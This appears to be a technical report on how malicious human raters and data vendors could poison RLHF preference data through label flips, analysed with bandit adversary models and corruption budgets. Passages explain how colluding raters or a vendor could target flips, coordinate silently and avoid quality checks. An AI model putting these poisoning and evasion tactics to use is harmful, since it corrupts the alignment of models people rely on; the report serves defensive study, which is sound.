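# Adaptive and oblivious adversary models for malicious human raters in RLHF

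## Preference labels, corruption and the kinds of adversary

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A rater sees a prompt with two candidate answers and says which one is better. The developer collects thousands of these comparisons and uses them to train the model to give the kind of answer that raters prefer. This relies on raters reporting what they think. Some may instead want to harm the model, and an easy way to try is to report the opposite of their honest preference.

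Theorists have worked out how much damage dishonest feedback can do to a learning algorithm and how to limit it. Each theorem is proved for a particular kind of adversary. An oblivious adversary chooses all the corruption before learning starts, while an adaptive one watches the learner and reacts. A guarantee proved for oblivious adversaries may fail against adaptive ones, so calling a preference-data pipeline robust requires specifying what the malicious raters know and when they learn it.

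It is hard to tell how many raters are malicious, but some are certainly unreliable. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that OpenAI has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models and that several lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. That is corner-cutting rather than sabotage, but it suggests that developers cannot take for granted how contractors produce their work. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) calls a malicious annotator who can change only the preference label (a label flip), and not the prompt or either answer, arguably the most realistic case. Attackers who can insert their own prompts and answers have more power, but they need more access than a rater normally has.

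### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual way to turn comparisons into something trainable is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a hidden reward r(x, y), and it makes the better answer likely, but not certain, to win:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

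How often each answer wins depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, each answer wins half the time. The better answer wins about 73% of comparisons when the difference is 1 and about 88% when it is 2. Honest raters therefore often favour the worse answer, so one such label doesn't prove bad intent.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes the two standard ways to train a language model on preference labels. In ordinary RLHF, the developer first fits a reward model by finding the rewards that make the collected labels most probable. The developer then trains the policy (the language model, seen as a rule for producing answers) to score well on that reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference version.

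Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It trains the policy π directly on the comparisons. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, with reference policy π₀ and a constant β that sets how strongly the reference holds the policy back, the loss is

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] ),

where every probability is for the given prompt. The expression in the outer brackets measures how much more the new policy favours the winner over the loser than the reference policy did. It takes the place of the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula. A label flip swaps y⁺ and y⁻, which reverses the sign of that expression, and training then rewards the policy for moving towards the answer that the rater honestly thought worse. In ordinary RLHF the same swap enters one stage earlier, when the developer fits the reward model.

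### Bandits, regret and bounds

Most theorems about corrupted feedback are about bandits, a much simpler setting than language models. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version. In each of T rounds, an algorithm picks one of K options, called arms, and sees a reward for that arm only. It doesn't know the average rewards beforehand, so it has to spend some rounds trying arms that may turn out to be poor.

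In the dueling bandit, a variant closer to RLHF, the learner picks two options and sees only which one won. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, use it to model preference learning with hostile raters. The learner gets a prompt, chooses two answers, and receives a label that follows a Bradley–Terry-type formula unless an adversary flips it.

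A bandit learner chooses each comparison based on earlier labels, but in practice many pipelines collect the comparisons once and train on the finished dataset. In that setting, an adversary is sample-adaptive if it sees the drawn sample before corrupting it, and sample-oblivious if it must commit to its corruption before seeing the sample.

Regret is the standard measure of how badly a bandit learner does. If μ* is the average reward of the best arm and μ(aₜ) that of the arm chosen in round t, then

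R(T) = μ*·T − Σₜ μ(aₜ).

Suppose the best answer is worth 0.8 on average and the learner spends 200 rounds on an answer worth 0.7 before it settles on the best. Its regret is 200 × 0.1 = 20, however long the run. If regret stops growing, as it does here, or grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If regret grows in proportion to T, the learner keeps choosing worse answers for as long as it runs. In Di and colleagues' dueling version, each round adds the shortfalls of both chosen answers, so comparing the best answer with a bad one still adds to the regret.

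An upper bound on regret guarantees that a particular algorithm's regret stays below a stated level against every adversary of a given kind with a given corruption budget, which is a cap on how much feedback the adversary can change. A lower bound means that, whichever algorithm the developer picks, some situation or some adversary within the budget makes the regret at least a certain size. When the two bounds match up to constant and logarithmic factors, no other algorithm can improve the worst case by much.

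Even with honest feedback, there is a lower bound on the reward a learner loses by not always choosing the best arm. Slivkins proves this using K arms that each give a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except for one that does so with probability (1 + ε)/2. Telling that arm from the others takes about 1/ε² trials per arm. With 10 arms and ε = 0.01, that is about 10,000 trials each, or 100,000 in all, so a learner with only 100,000 rounds needs roughly the whole run to find the best arm. The best arm gives an average of ε/2 = 0.005 more reward per round than the others, so the learner loses about 500 in total. In general, the lower bound over T rounds is √(KT) up to a constant factor. Here √(10 × 100,000) = 1,000, which is within a factor of two of the estimated loss.

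### Three adversaries in one round

The kinds of adversary differ in when they must decide how to corrupt the labels. One round of a dueling bandit with corrupted labels has five steps.

1. **History.** The round begins with a record of earlier comparisons and labels.
2. **Learner's choice.** The learner sets probabilities over the possible comparisons and draws one.
3. **Honest feedback.** The comparison produces an honest label.
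4. **Corruption.** The adversary leaves the label alone or flips it.
5. **Update.** The learner receives the label, without knowing whether it is honest, and revises its estimates.

An *oblivious adversary* chooses how it will corrupt the labels before the run starts. It may know the algorithm, and it may prepare a long list of instructions (such as "in round 17, flip the label if answer P is in the pair"), but it can't change the list in response to what happens during the run.

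A *before-choice adaptive adversary* knows the history and can make a new plan each round, but it must fix that plan before the learner draws an arm. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced the corruption model that much of the later work builds on, and its adversary is of this type. The adversary sees every arm's uncorrupted reward for the current round and knows the probabilities with which the learner will choose each arm, but not the result of the draw.

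In the model of Di and colleagues, an *after-choice adaptive adversary* also sees the selected pair and the honest label before deciding whether to flip the label. They argue that this order is realistic, unlike the one in an earlier dueling-bandit model by Agarwal and colleagues, where the adversary corrupts a whole matrix of possible comparisons before the learner selects one. The argument is persuasive about the order, because a rater reads the two answers before labelling them. It does not establish that the rater knows the history or anything else about the training run.

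The difference between these adversaries depends largely on the learner's use of chance. According to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), the distinction between oblivious and non-oblivious adversaries matters only if the learner randomises, because an adversary can simulate a deterministic learner and prepare the worst sequence in advance. That holds when the adversary sets all the rewards. With raters, the honest labels are random as well, so an oblivious adversary can't simulate even a deterministic learner exactly. A before-choice adversary sees the history, so it can work out a deterministic learner's next choice and loses nothing by acting before that choice is made. Lykouris and colleagues give this as the reason many standard deterministic algorithms are fragile under corruption.

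An adversary with more knowledge can do anything that one with less can, because it can ignore what it knows. With the budget held fixed, an upper bound proved against an after-choice adversary therefore also holds against before-choice and oblivious ones. Lower bounds carry over in the opposite direction, because an adaptive adversary can force any damage that an oblivious one can. It is a mistake to apply an upper bound proved only for oblivious corruption to raters who can react.

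### Counting the corruption

Holding the budget fixed takes some care, because the literature counts corruption in two ways. Let cₜ(a) be the change that the adversary would make in round t if the learner chose a (for RLHF, a pair of answers). For label flips it is 1 if the adversary would flip and 0 if not. Then

C = Σₜ |cₜ(aₜ)| and C∞ = Σₜ maxₐ |cₜ(a)|.

C is the number of labels the adversary actually changed. C∞ is the number of rounds in which at least one possible choice by the learner would have triggered a flip, whether or not the learner made that choice. Some papers add up the sizes of the changes and others count corrupted rounds. Di and colleagues note that the two totals are equal for label flips, because every flip has size 1.

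Take three answers, P, Q and R, and an adversary who wants P to look bad.

| Round | Adversary's plan | Learner compares | Adds to C | Adds to C∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flip if P is in the pair | P and Q | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Flip if P is in the pair | Q and R | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Leave every label alone | P and R | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1 | 2 |

In round 2 the adversary was ready to flip the label if the learner chose P, but the learner did not, so the round adds to C∞ but not to C. The corruption on the chosen pair is never more than the maximum over all pairs, so C is at most C∞. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022) state this inequality for numerical rewards in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*.

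The gap between the two adversaries can become very large over a long run. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversary who spoils the reward whenever the learner tries the best arm. An unprotected learner soon concludes that the arm is poor and rarely returns to it, so an adversary who sees the choice first may need only on the order of log T changes over T rounds. An adversary who must commit before the choice has to spoil the best arm in every round to get the same effect. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) shows that the timing of the adversary's move and the way its changes are counted are two descriptions of the same thing.

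Papers also differ on which rewards they use to calculate regret. Lykouris and colleagues use the corrupted rewards, as if the learner had earned them. Wang and colleagues use the uncorrupted rewards, which is surely right for RLHF because flipping a label doesn't change how good an answer is. The two versions of regret differ by at most 2C∞.

The vocabulary is in a worse state than the mathematics. The same word stands for different adversaries, and the same letter for different counts.

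| Source | Oblivious | Before-choice adaptive | After-choice adaptive | Symbol for labels within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slivkins | oblivious | adaptive | – | – |
| Lykouris and colleagues | – | adaptive | – | C |
| Di and colleagues | – | weak | strong | – |
| Liu and colleagues | – | weak | strong | C∞ |
| Wang and colleagues | weak | medium | strong | C′ |

An algorithm that is "robust to weak adversaries" in Liu and colleagues' sense withstands people who follow the whole run and adjust to it, whereas Wang and colleagues use the phrase for a guarantee that doesn't cover anyone who adjusts. The meaning of C also varies, so a regret bound with a term in C can be interpreted only by checking the paper's definition. The bound is a stronger result if C counts the labels the adversary changed than if it counts all the labels the adversary could have changed.

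### The running example

The rest of this report uses one example. A developer buys 100,000 comparisons from four data vendors, each of which supplies 25,000. Each comparison has only one label, so the developer cannot check that label against another. The example has two cases, each with a different adversary.

- **The ring** is a group of raters who act together. They receive 1,000 of the 100,000 comparisons at random and may flip all of them.
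- **The vendor** is one of the four suppliers. It labels its 25,000 comparisons, picks 1,000 of them as it likes, and flips those.

Either way, at most 1,000 labels are flipped, or 1% of the data. That would be hard to notice from the totals, because if the two answers in a typical comparison differed in reward by 1, honest raters would prefer the lower-reward answer about 27% of the time, which is some 27,000 labels. But the ring has to take the comparisons it happens to get, while the vendor can search 25,000 for the ones where a flipped label does the most harm.

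The example counts each comparison as one round, so T = 100,000. For bounds that depend on the number of options, it uses K = 10 candidate answers. Other bounds assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d features, which are numbers describing a prompt and an answer, and that the learner has to estimate the weights. For these bounds, d = 100. The calculations leave out constants and logarithms, so they show how the bounds compare but do not predict a real model's loss. By this calculation, the unavoidable regret with 10 answers and only honest labels is √(KT) = 1,000, out of a worst possible total of 100,000.

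## Finding out what raters and data vendors can see

The ring and the vendor differ in what they can see before they flip a label. To pick an adversary model, a developer needs to know what each person who handles labels can see. The easiest way to find out is to list those people and, for each one, go through the information an attack could use.

In the table below, the "current model" is the one the developer is training, which may be newer than any public version. "Training order" is the order in which the training algorithm receives the comparisons. The "combining rule" turns several labels for one comparison into a single label, for instance by majority vote. "Labels kept" are those that pass the quality checks.

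| Who | Pair shown | Own past labels | Other people's labels | Current model's answers | Model weights | Training order | Combining rule | Labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone contractor | Yes | Yes, with notes | No, unless hired to review others | Often, but without knowing which model wrote them | No | No | No | No |
| Group of contractors | Yes, for all members | Yes | Members' only | Often, as above | No | No | Partly, by comparing notes | Partly, by seeing who loses work |
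| Data vendor | Yes, for all it supplies | Yes | Its own raters', not other vendors' | Often | No | No, only the order of delivery | Its own, not the developer's | Those it delivers, not those the developer keeps |
| End user who votes | Yes | Yes | No | Sometimes | No | No | No | No |
| Employee with access to training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rows for contractors and vendors rest on reporting and workers' accounts, mostly from 2025 and 2026. Their "no" entries for weights, training order and the combining rule are inferred from how little contractors and vendors learn about the rest of the process. The rows for end users and employees are assumptions about an ordinary company, and a developer should replace them with its own access records. "No" means only that the role doesn't provide the information. Someone in that role can still guess it or get it from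 a friend, and if the developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can see the weights of that version.

### What contractors know about the model

Josh Dzieza spoke to more than 30 data workers for *You Could Be Next*, a feature in The Verge that Longreads summarised. One of them, whom he calls Katya, joined a project at Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data. Her managers called the customer only "the client" and didn't explain what the project was for. Dzieza describes this as normal in the industry. Projects have codenames, and a worker who discovers the customer's identity isn't allowed to tell even colleagues.

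Other contractors know whose model they are working on. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. They don't see usernames, but they can see whole conversations, and internal documents indicate that part of their job is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. Contractors hired through Outlier and Alignerr knew that they were reading chats with Meta AI, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*. A rater at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, told the Guardian that she had worked on Gemini 1.0, 2.0 and 2.5 (reprinted as casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, 2025). So a developer shouldn't count on raters not knowing which model they are training.

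A contractor who knows that the model is ChatGPT still doesn't know how the latest reward model scores two answers or which comparisons the developer will collect next. An adaptive adversary in a bandit theorem knows much more, because it has the record of earlier choices and labels and can use it to work out the learner's current estimates.

Raters do have the instructions for judging answers. Futurism described safety guidelines from Surge AI, a vendor that hires contractors through its subsidiary DataAnnotation.Tech to train models such as Anthropic's Claude. The guidelines covered subjects including medical advice, hate speech and sexually explicit content. Honest raters need such criteria, but the criteria also help a saboteur identify the answer the developer least wants to reward.

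People whose job is to make the learner fail probably have the best view of it. Dzieza describes contractors who write "stumpers", prompts that the customer's model cannot answer well. One linguist used to submit three or four pieces of work a week, but late in 2025 he was lucky to manage one, because the model could now find the right papers on any obscure theory or language he asked about. He could see the model's abilities change, but only through its answers.

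Raters doing ordinary comparison work learn less about the model. Contractors on a Meta project told Business Insider that their tasks included ranking several models' performance. These raters see many answers but may not know whether a given one came from the current model, an older version or a competitor. The table therefore separates seeing the answers from knowing which model wrote them.

### What contractors learn from one another

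Data workers often share chat channels. Katya's first project had hundreds of people in a Slack channel, and a graphic designer whom Dzieza interviewed found about 5,000 in hers. Much of the discussion was about when the next tasks would arrive and whether workers could have more hours. Contractors on OpenAI projects also use Slack to ask each other for advice, and according to Cox they often post an example of someone's work and ask, "Is this AI?" Members of such channels see some of each other's work, but much less than a running record of everyone's labels.

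Vendors can restrict this contact. When Mercor ended the designer's project and offered workers the same job at lower pay, it gave them a new Slack with two channels and no direct messages. That may make coordination harder, but it can't prevent it. After Mercor's representatives deleted complaints from the company's own Reddit forum, two unofficial forums appeared where workers could speak freely. The Data Labelers Association in Nairobi has 800 members, according to an AFP report in casilli.fr's *New Report by AFP*. These groups exist to talk about pay and conditions, and there is no reason to suspect them of sabotage, but they show that raters can find each other without the vendor's help.

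A malicious group would gain most from learning about the quality checks. On some OpenAI projects, contractors who review others' work are instructed not to explain why they suspect someone of using AI, since it is "easier for them to hide if they know what you look for". A lone contractor who loses the job may learn very little about the checks. Workers told Dzieza that people on Surge AI's platform often find out they have been let go when their task list is suddenly empty. Ten people working together could compare who lost work and who didn't. If one of them were a reviewer, the group would know what reviewers look for and would also see the work of people outside the group.

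The ring in the running example could therefore know its members' 1,000 comparisons, all the labels its members gave and perhaps some of the checks. It would know nothing about most of the other 99,000 comparisons. Each comparison has only one label, so there would be no rule for combining labels for the ring to discover.

### What vendors can see and do

A vendor can see much more than any of its raters. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). A company like this can store every comparison it handles, along with who labelled it and how long they took. In the running example, the vendor can collect all 25,000 honest labels first and then decide which 1,000 to change. A contractor normally has to submit one task before seeing the next, so they must decide whether to flip a label without knowing whether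 a better target is coming.

The adversary could be one person within the company. For example, a manager with permission to edit the database could change labels without the raters or the owners knowing, and the result would look the same to the developer as if the whole company were malicious.

Vendors may also supply more than labels. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, assume that whoever collects the dataset provides the questions and answers, so a malicious annotator can change only the rankings. This assumption describes a rater reasonably well, but it poorly describes a vendor whose staff write prompts, ideal answers and grading checklists. Dzieza found contractors doing all three. Someone who writes both answers can make a harmful one look attractive and then label it honestly. A bound on label flips gives no protection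 against this, because no label has been flipped.

An adversary also benefits from controlling who labels what. Katya's colleagues rushed to grab tasks as soon as they appeared, so they had little say over which comparisons they received. A dishonest vendor could send chosen comparisons to colluding raters. If the developer assigns comparisons at random, the vendor can't do this, and colluding raters have to work with the comparisons they get.

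A vendor knows how much data it has sold but may not know what share of the dataset that is. The vendor in the example supplied 25,000 comparisons, and it can work out that this is a quarter of the dataset only if it knows that the total is 100,000. AI companies buy from competing vendors, and a senior employee at one large data company told Dzieza that the customers "want to keep us in the dark". A vendor may therefore have to guess whether its labels will dominate the data on some subject or be only a small part of it.

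Vendors get some information about the learner from the pattern of orders. In a typical sequence that Dzieza describes, a developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry, orders a batch of chemistry data, and pauses the project to see how the data affects the model. It may then ask for something slightly different, such as organic chemistry only. The vendor never sees the weights or the test scores, but it can infer where the model is still weak. This information is slower and less precise than the round-by-round history in the bandit model, but it is more than an oblivious adversary has.

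Developers often rely on the vendor to catch cheating, which only works if the vendor is honest. Vendor staff who run the monitoring software and hire the reviewers can exempt their own changes to the labels from monitoring and review. A developer worried about its vendor has to check a sample of the labels itself or pay a third party to do it.

### Seeing the answers before labelling

Raters always see the two answers before they label them, but they rarely see the learner's state. They therefore fit neither the usual oblivious adversary, who knows nothing about the run, nor the usual adaptive one, who follows it closely.

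| | Decides before seeing the pair | Decides after seeing the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't follow the run | Oblivious adversary | Ordinary malicious rater |
| Follows the run | Before-choice adaptive adversary | After-choice adaptive adversary |

Di and colleagues object that the earlier model of Agarwal and colleagues allows only a finite list of options, which makes it hard to apply to language models. They also object that its adversary acts before the learner has chosen a pair.

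They are right, and the earlier model is unrealistic because it gives the adversary more information than a rater has in one respect and less in another. With 10 candidate answers there are 45 possible pairs. The adversary in Agarwal and colleagues' model sees the honest result for all 45, though a rater sees only one. But that adversary also has to commit to its changes without knowing which pair the learner will use, while a rater knows which pair they are judging.

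The timing makes a large difference when flips are scarce. Suppose a rater labels 1,000 comparisons, expects to be able to flip 10 without being caught, and wants to corrupt the 50 that pair a dangerous answer with a safe one. If the rater had to choose 10 positions in the queue beforehand, an average of only 0.5 flips would land on those 50. A rater who reads the answers first can use all 10 flips on them by simply preferring the dangerous answer the first 10 times there is one, without knowing anything about the training run.

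Di and colleagues also let the adversary see the honest label before deciding, so their model fits both a malicious rater and a vendor's manager who alters other people's labels. This gives the rater hardly any extra information, because the honest label is the rater's own opinion. It matters more for the manager, who can read what each rater submitted and reverse it.

Besides the pair, an after-choice adversary may know things that most raters don't. An upper bound against this adversary also covers a rater who sees only the pair, but it may be more pessimistic than that rater warrants. How much more depends on the bound and is worked out in a later section. An upper bound that relies on the adversary committing before the choice may fail to cover what a rater does with the pair, even if it assumes the rater knows far more about the run than real raters do.

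### Carelessness, shortcuts and sabotage

Raters can produce unreliable labels without being malicious. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. Among workers who had an estimated time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. And 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The survey measures workers' views of their conditions rather than how many labels they get wrong, but those conditions probably affect the labels.

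Time pressure also leads people to use AI. At Mercor, workers install a program called Insightful, which tracks their computer activity. Dzieza spoke to a retail expert whose target time had dropped from eight hours per task to three and a half. She switched the program off and asked chatbots for help. The OpenAI contractors who lost their jobs in 2026 seem to have had similar motives. One showed Cox a termination letter about the "authenticity" of their work and said they had "just needed a little boost". Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms used AI to complete a task. These people were trying to get through their work, and nothing in their accounts suggests they wanted to make the model worse.

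In 1,000 comparisons where the better answer has a reward 1 higher than the other, honest raters would prefer the better answer about 730 times. Raters clicking at random would choose it about 500 times, and raters who always reversed their honest preference would choose it about 270 times. Random labels carry no information about which answer is better, but reversed labels favor the worse answer, and it takes an equal number of honest labels to cancel them out.

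If a rater asks a chatbot which answer is better, the labels follow the chatbot's preferences, which may be sensible on most comparisons and wrong on a few. If hundreds of contractors ask the same chatbot, they will tend to be wrong on the same comparisons. Those errors won't average out as errors from random clicking do, even though nobody planned them or is reacting to the training run.

In the bounds, every label that differs from the honest one counts against the corruption budget, whether the rater was hostile, tired or in a hurry. If contractors clicked at random on 2% of the 100,000 comparisons, about half of those 2,000 labels would differ from the honest ones. That is about 1,000 changed labels, as many as the ring or the vendor can flip. A developer who counts only suspected saboteurs will therefore set the budget too low.

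Motive matters for detection. The reviewers on OpenAI projects look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and people who finish very quickly. Those are reasonable signs of a shortcut. But a saboteur who reads both answers carefully and then picks the worse one doesn't need AI and takes as long as an honest rater, so their activity in monitoring software would look like a diligent worker's.

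There is much less evidence of deliberate sabotage than of shortcuts. One contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst response to sabotage the training, and at other times paid no attention and chose at random. This account is anonymous and unconfirmed, and a developer can't infer from it how common such behaviour is.

Cases in which a company or court has confirmed that a paid rater falsified preferences to damage a model are hard to find. Such sabotage may be rare, but it may also go unnoticed, because honest raters disagree so often that a few reversed labels look like ordinary differences of opinion. A company that did notice would have little reason to publicise it. Some workers do have grounds for resentment. In the survey by Communications Workers of America, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's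 jobs, and 36% believed it would replace their own. But most people who resent their work still do it, so these figures don't show how common sabotage is.

The contractor who admitted to choosing bad answers wasn't sure it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. The contractor could tell which answer was worse but had no way to see what the model learned from the label.

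## Counting the labels a group of raters could change

A developer may need the pessimistic bounds against after-choice adversaries because raters see both answers before labelling them. Whether it does depends on how many labels the malicious raters change (C) and how many they could change (C∞). The developer can estimate both from records of who received which comparisons and whether they could turn any down.

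### Reacting and planning ahead

Liu and colleagues show in four steps that reacting to the learner's choice is equivalent to planning a response to every possible choice.

1. Take an after-choice adversary. In round t it knows the history H and the pair a that the learner has chosen, and the corruption it applies depends on both. Call this f(H, a).
2. Just before the learner chooses, the adversary already knows H. Only a is missing, so it can work out f(H, a) for every possible pair and write the results in a list, cₜ(a).
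3. The learner chooses aₜ, and the adversary applies the entry cₜ(aₜ). The label is the same as if the adversary had waited to see the pair before deciding.
4. The other entries in the list have no effect. If the total counts only the entries that the adversary used, it equals C, which is what the after-choice adversary spent.

An after-choice adversary can also follow any such list, so the equivalence holds in both directions. A before-choice adversary can have a list too, but it must limit the round's corruption without knowing which entry will apply. Its total must therefore count the largest entry in each round, which gives C∞.

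A rater who always prefers the answer that recommends a certain product is following such a list, even if it is unwritten, because the rule covers every pair that could come up. If the rater's decision also depends on their honest opinion, the list needs two entries for each pair. The label for any given pair still has two possible values, and the flips can change the probability of each by at most 1. Counting 1 for the round is therefore never too low.

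### Random assignment

Liu and colleagues don't discuss raters, but their definitions have a useful consequence for them. Suppose the developer assigns comparisons to raters at random, whatever the answers say. If a comparison goes to someone outside a malicious group, every entry in the group's list for that round is zero. If it goes to a member, the largest entry is at most 1. Adding up the rounds gives

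C∞ ≤ the number of comparisons the group receives.

This holds even though the members see every pair before they label it. A guarantee proved only for before-choice adversaries therefore covers them, as long as the developer sets the corruption budget to the number of comparisons the group receives, not the number the group is expected to flip. If the ring flips all 1,000 of its labels, C and C∞ are both 1,000. If it flips only 200, C falls to 200 but C∞ can still be 1,000.

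*Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) uses a similar count. Its adversary first chooses which rounds to corrupt and can then change anything in those rounds, including the prompt. The budget is the number of rounds it chooses.

The inference about raters depends on three conditions:

- The choice of rater ignores the two answers. The developer can even draw the rater's name after the learner has chosen the pair, as long as the draw doesn't depend on the pair. It may depend on the prompt, because the maximum in C∞ covers only the options open to the learner in that round, as the definition in *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) makes explicit. Sending medical prompts to doctors therefore doesn't increase the count, although it lets a ring of doctors corrupt a larger share of the medical labels. If the learner chooses the prompts as well, this kind of routing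 breaks the argument.
- Raters label everything they receive. They can't skip a comparison or swap it with someone else.
- Raters can affect only their own labels. The group has a longer reach if one member reviews other people's work, or if a quality check throws out honest labels because they disagree with the ring's.

### Picking tasks

Letting raters skip comparisons raises C∞. Suppose the ring can look through 5,000 random comparisons and label only the 1,000 it likes best. It still changes at most 1,000 labels, but any of the 5,000 could be among them.

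| How comparisons reach the adversary | Labels changed (C) | Labels within reach (C∞) |
|---|---|---|
| The ring gets 1,000 at random and must label them all | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The ring gets 5,000 at random and may skip 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| The ring can browse all 100,000 and label any 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| The vendor labels 25,000 and alters 1,000 | 1,000 | 25,000 |

These are the largest values possible under each arrangement. Workers who rush to grab tasks without seeing them are like the ring in the first row, because they can't choose tasks based on the answers.

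The vendor changes as many labels as the ring but has 25 times as many within reach. Papers define C differently. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* uses it for the labels within reach, so the vendor's C in its bounds is 25,000, not 1,000.

The maximum C∞ is 25,000, but the vendor can stay below it. Once the vendor has made its 1,000 flips, its list for every later round contains only zeros. If it uses up its flips halfway through its comparisons, C∞ is 12,500. If it also knows the history and the learner is deterministic, it can lower C∞ further by planning a flip only for the pair it knows is coming. Liu and colleagues use this method to make C∞ equal to C, which would be 1,000 for the vendor. The developer can't see the vendor's plan, so it has to plan for 25,000.

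Predicting the learner's choices doesn't raise the maximum number of labels the ring could change, because the ring still has no access to the other 99,000 comparisons. But it does limit how much a low C∞ helps the learner. Liu and colleagues prove that a deterministic learner's worst-case loss grows as fast with C∞ as with C, so a learner has to randomise to get a better guarantee from C∞.

The round-by-round argument doesn't apply to a vendor that collects all its labels before altering any, because the vendor can decide whether to flip an early label after seeing later comparisons. This case is closer to corruption of a fixed dataset, which a later section covers.

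Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, describe how an adversary who could corrupt many results can exploit learners that use importance weighting, which divides each observed reward by the probability of the choice that produced it. If the learner makes some choice 1% of the time, each reward from that choice is multiplied by 100. An adversary who commits before seeing the choice gains nothing from this weighting on average, because the large weight applies only 1% of the time. An adversary who sees the choice first can wait for the rare one and corrupt only that result. In the running example, a choice made 1% of the time would appear in about 250 of the vendor's comparisons but only about 10 of the ring's. The vendor could flip all 250 and still have 750 flips left.

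Random assignment produces worse matches when some people are better suited to certain tasks. Academic conferences face this problem when reviewers bid for papers and some agree to bid for each other's. Jecmen and colleagues proposed capping the probability that any reviewer gets any particular paper. According to *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026), the cap limits how often collusion succeeds but makes the match between reviewers and papers 5–15% worse. The loss may be smaller for preference labels, since many comparisons need no specialist, but it could be substantial for subjects such as law or medicine.

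### What coordination adds

Neither count depends on whether the raters know each other. If ten people flip 100 labels each, C is 1,000 either way. A bound against one adversary with a budget of 1,000 covers both cases, because one person with ten accounts could do anything the ten could do separately. Setting the budget at 100, based on what a lone rater could do, would be a mistake when ten might be working together.

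A group can increase its pooled budget by adding accounts or bribing more annotators, without anyone working longer hours. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) consider attackers who sign up on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, get hired through an outsourcing company, or pay existing annotators to submit false preferences. The paper assumes a cap on the number of flipped labels because fake accounts are hard to create in bulk and bribes cost money.

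A group doesn't have to communicate during the work. Its members can agree beforehand to prefer any answer that recommends a particular bank and then each apply the rule alone, so monitoring the work chat wouldn't reveal the agreement. Their errors would also favor the same answers, so adding members would strengthen the effect instead of averaging it out.

Honest raters' errors can also be correlated. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) presents a plausible hypothesis that developers should test: shared working conditions may lead many raters to make the same mistakes. A dataset would then be worth fewer independent labels than it contains. By the standard formula, n labels whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent labels. With a correlation of 0.5, three labels are worth only 1.5 independent ones.

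### Majority voting over three labels

Agreement between malicious raters matters most when several people label the same comparison and the majority decides. The running example has one label per comparison, so suppose instead that the developer buys three for each, or 300,000 in all. Assume that 10% of raters are malicious, that they flip every label, and that honest raters always agree with each other. If the developer assigns raters at random, the malicious side wins when at least two of the three are malicious:

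3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%.

Malicious raters form a majority in 2,800 of the 100,000 comparisons. In another 24.3% of comparisons, exactly one of the three raters is malicious, and the two honest raters outvote that rater.

Now suppose a dishonest vendor supplies all three labels for 10% of the comparisons and everyone else is honest. The malicious share of labels is still 10%, but the vendor decides the majority vote on all 10,000 of those comparisons, where three labels give no more protection than one.

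Malicious raters could also do the same damage with fewer flips if they coordinated. Under random assignment, a rater working alone doesn't know who else has the same comparison, so the group makes 30,000 flips to win the majority on 2,800 comparisons. If members could check which comparisons they shared, they could flip only the two votes they need on each of those. That would take 5,600 flips and make the group much harder to detect.

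The 2.8% figure rests on the assumption that honest raters always agree, and in practice they don't. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares ways of choosing annotators in PluriHarms, a set of harm ratings. Compared with using all the annotators, using only the most consistent ones changed the majority label for 17 prompts, and using only the least consistent changed it for 11. The least consistent annotators were also more permissive, so a small panel's verdict on harm can depend on who is on it.

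The next table gives the share of comparisons where the majority picks the worse answer, to show how much honest disagreement matters. In the second row, the better answer's reward is higher by 1, so each honest rater picks it about 73% of the time, independently of the others. Malicious raters report the opposite of their honest opinion.

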